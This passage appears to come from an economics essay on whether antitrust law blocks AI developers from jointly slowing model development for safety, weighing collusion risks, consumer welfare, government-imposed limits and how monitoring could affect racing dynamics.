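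Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and, in the essay, asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption to start work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and wants American developers to stay ahead of China's.

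The subscribers' case seems weakest on whether there was an agreement. An essay and three favourable replies set no schedule or limits. But the experiments on pricing show that sellers who watch each other closely can hold back without signing anything. Public statements may help them do it.

Hawley's worry has a sound economic basis. On Menlo's figures, if developers agreed to cut their spending on model development by a fifth, they would together save about $20 billion a year, whether or not anyone became safer. Outsiders could find it hard to tell a sincere slowdown from a cartel, since both would mean less research and fewer new models. The slowdown would be more likely to be sincere if the companies kept competing on price, spent the savings on safety and let outsiders decide when the pause should end.

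But a rule that protects only subscribers would leave out most of the people a catastrophe could harm. Most people, including many subscribers, would presumably accept slower progress that made a subscription worth $5 a month less if it noticeably reduced the risk of catastrophe. Antitrust law is a poor tool for weighing that trade if it considers only effects on buyers.

A government can avoid the conflict by imposing the limits itself, because developers then don't need to make an agreement. Government action has already slowed individual releases. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Rules that apply to every developer would also remove the advantage of staying outside a voluntary pact, at least within one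 country.

Developers could share safety tests and accident reports without agreeing on how fast to move, which should raise fewer antitrust concerns. A limit on speed would need closer monitoring, which would show each developer how capable its rivals were. In the racing model, teams with high enmity take the most risks when they know each other's capabilities, so if the agreement collapsed, the new race could be more dangerous than the original one.
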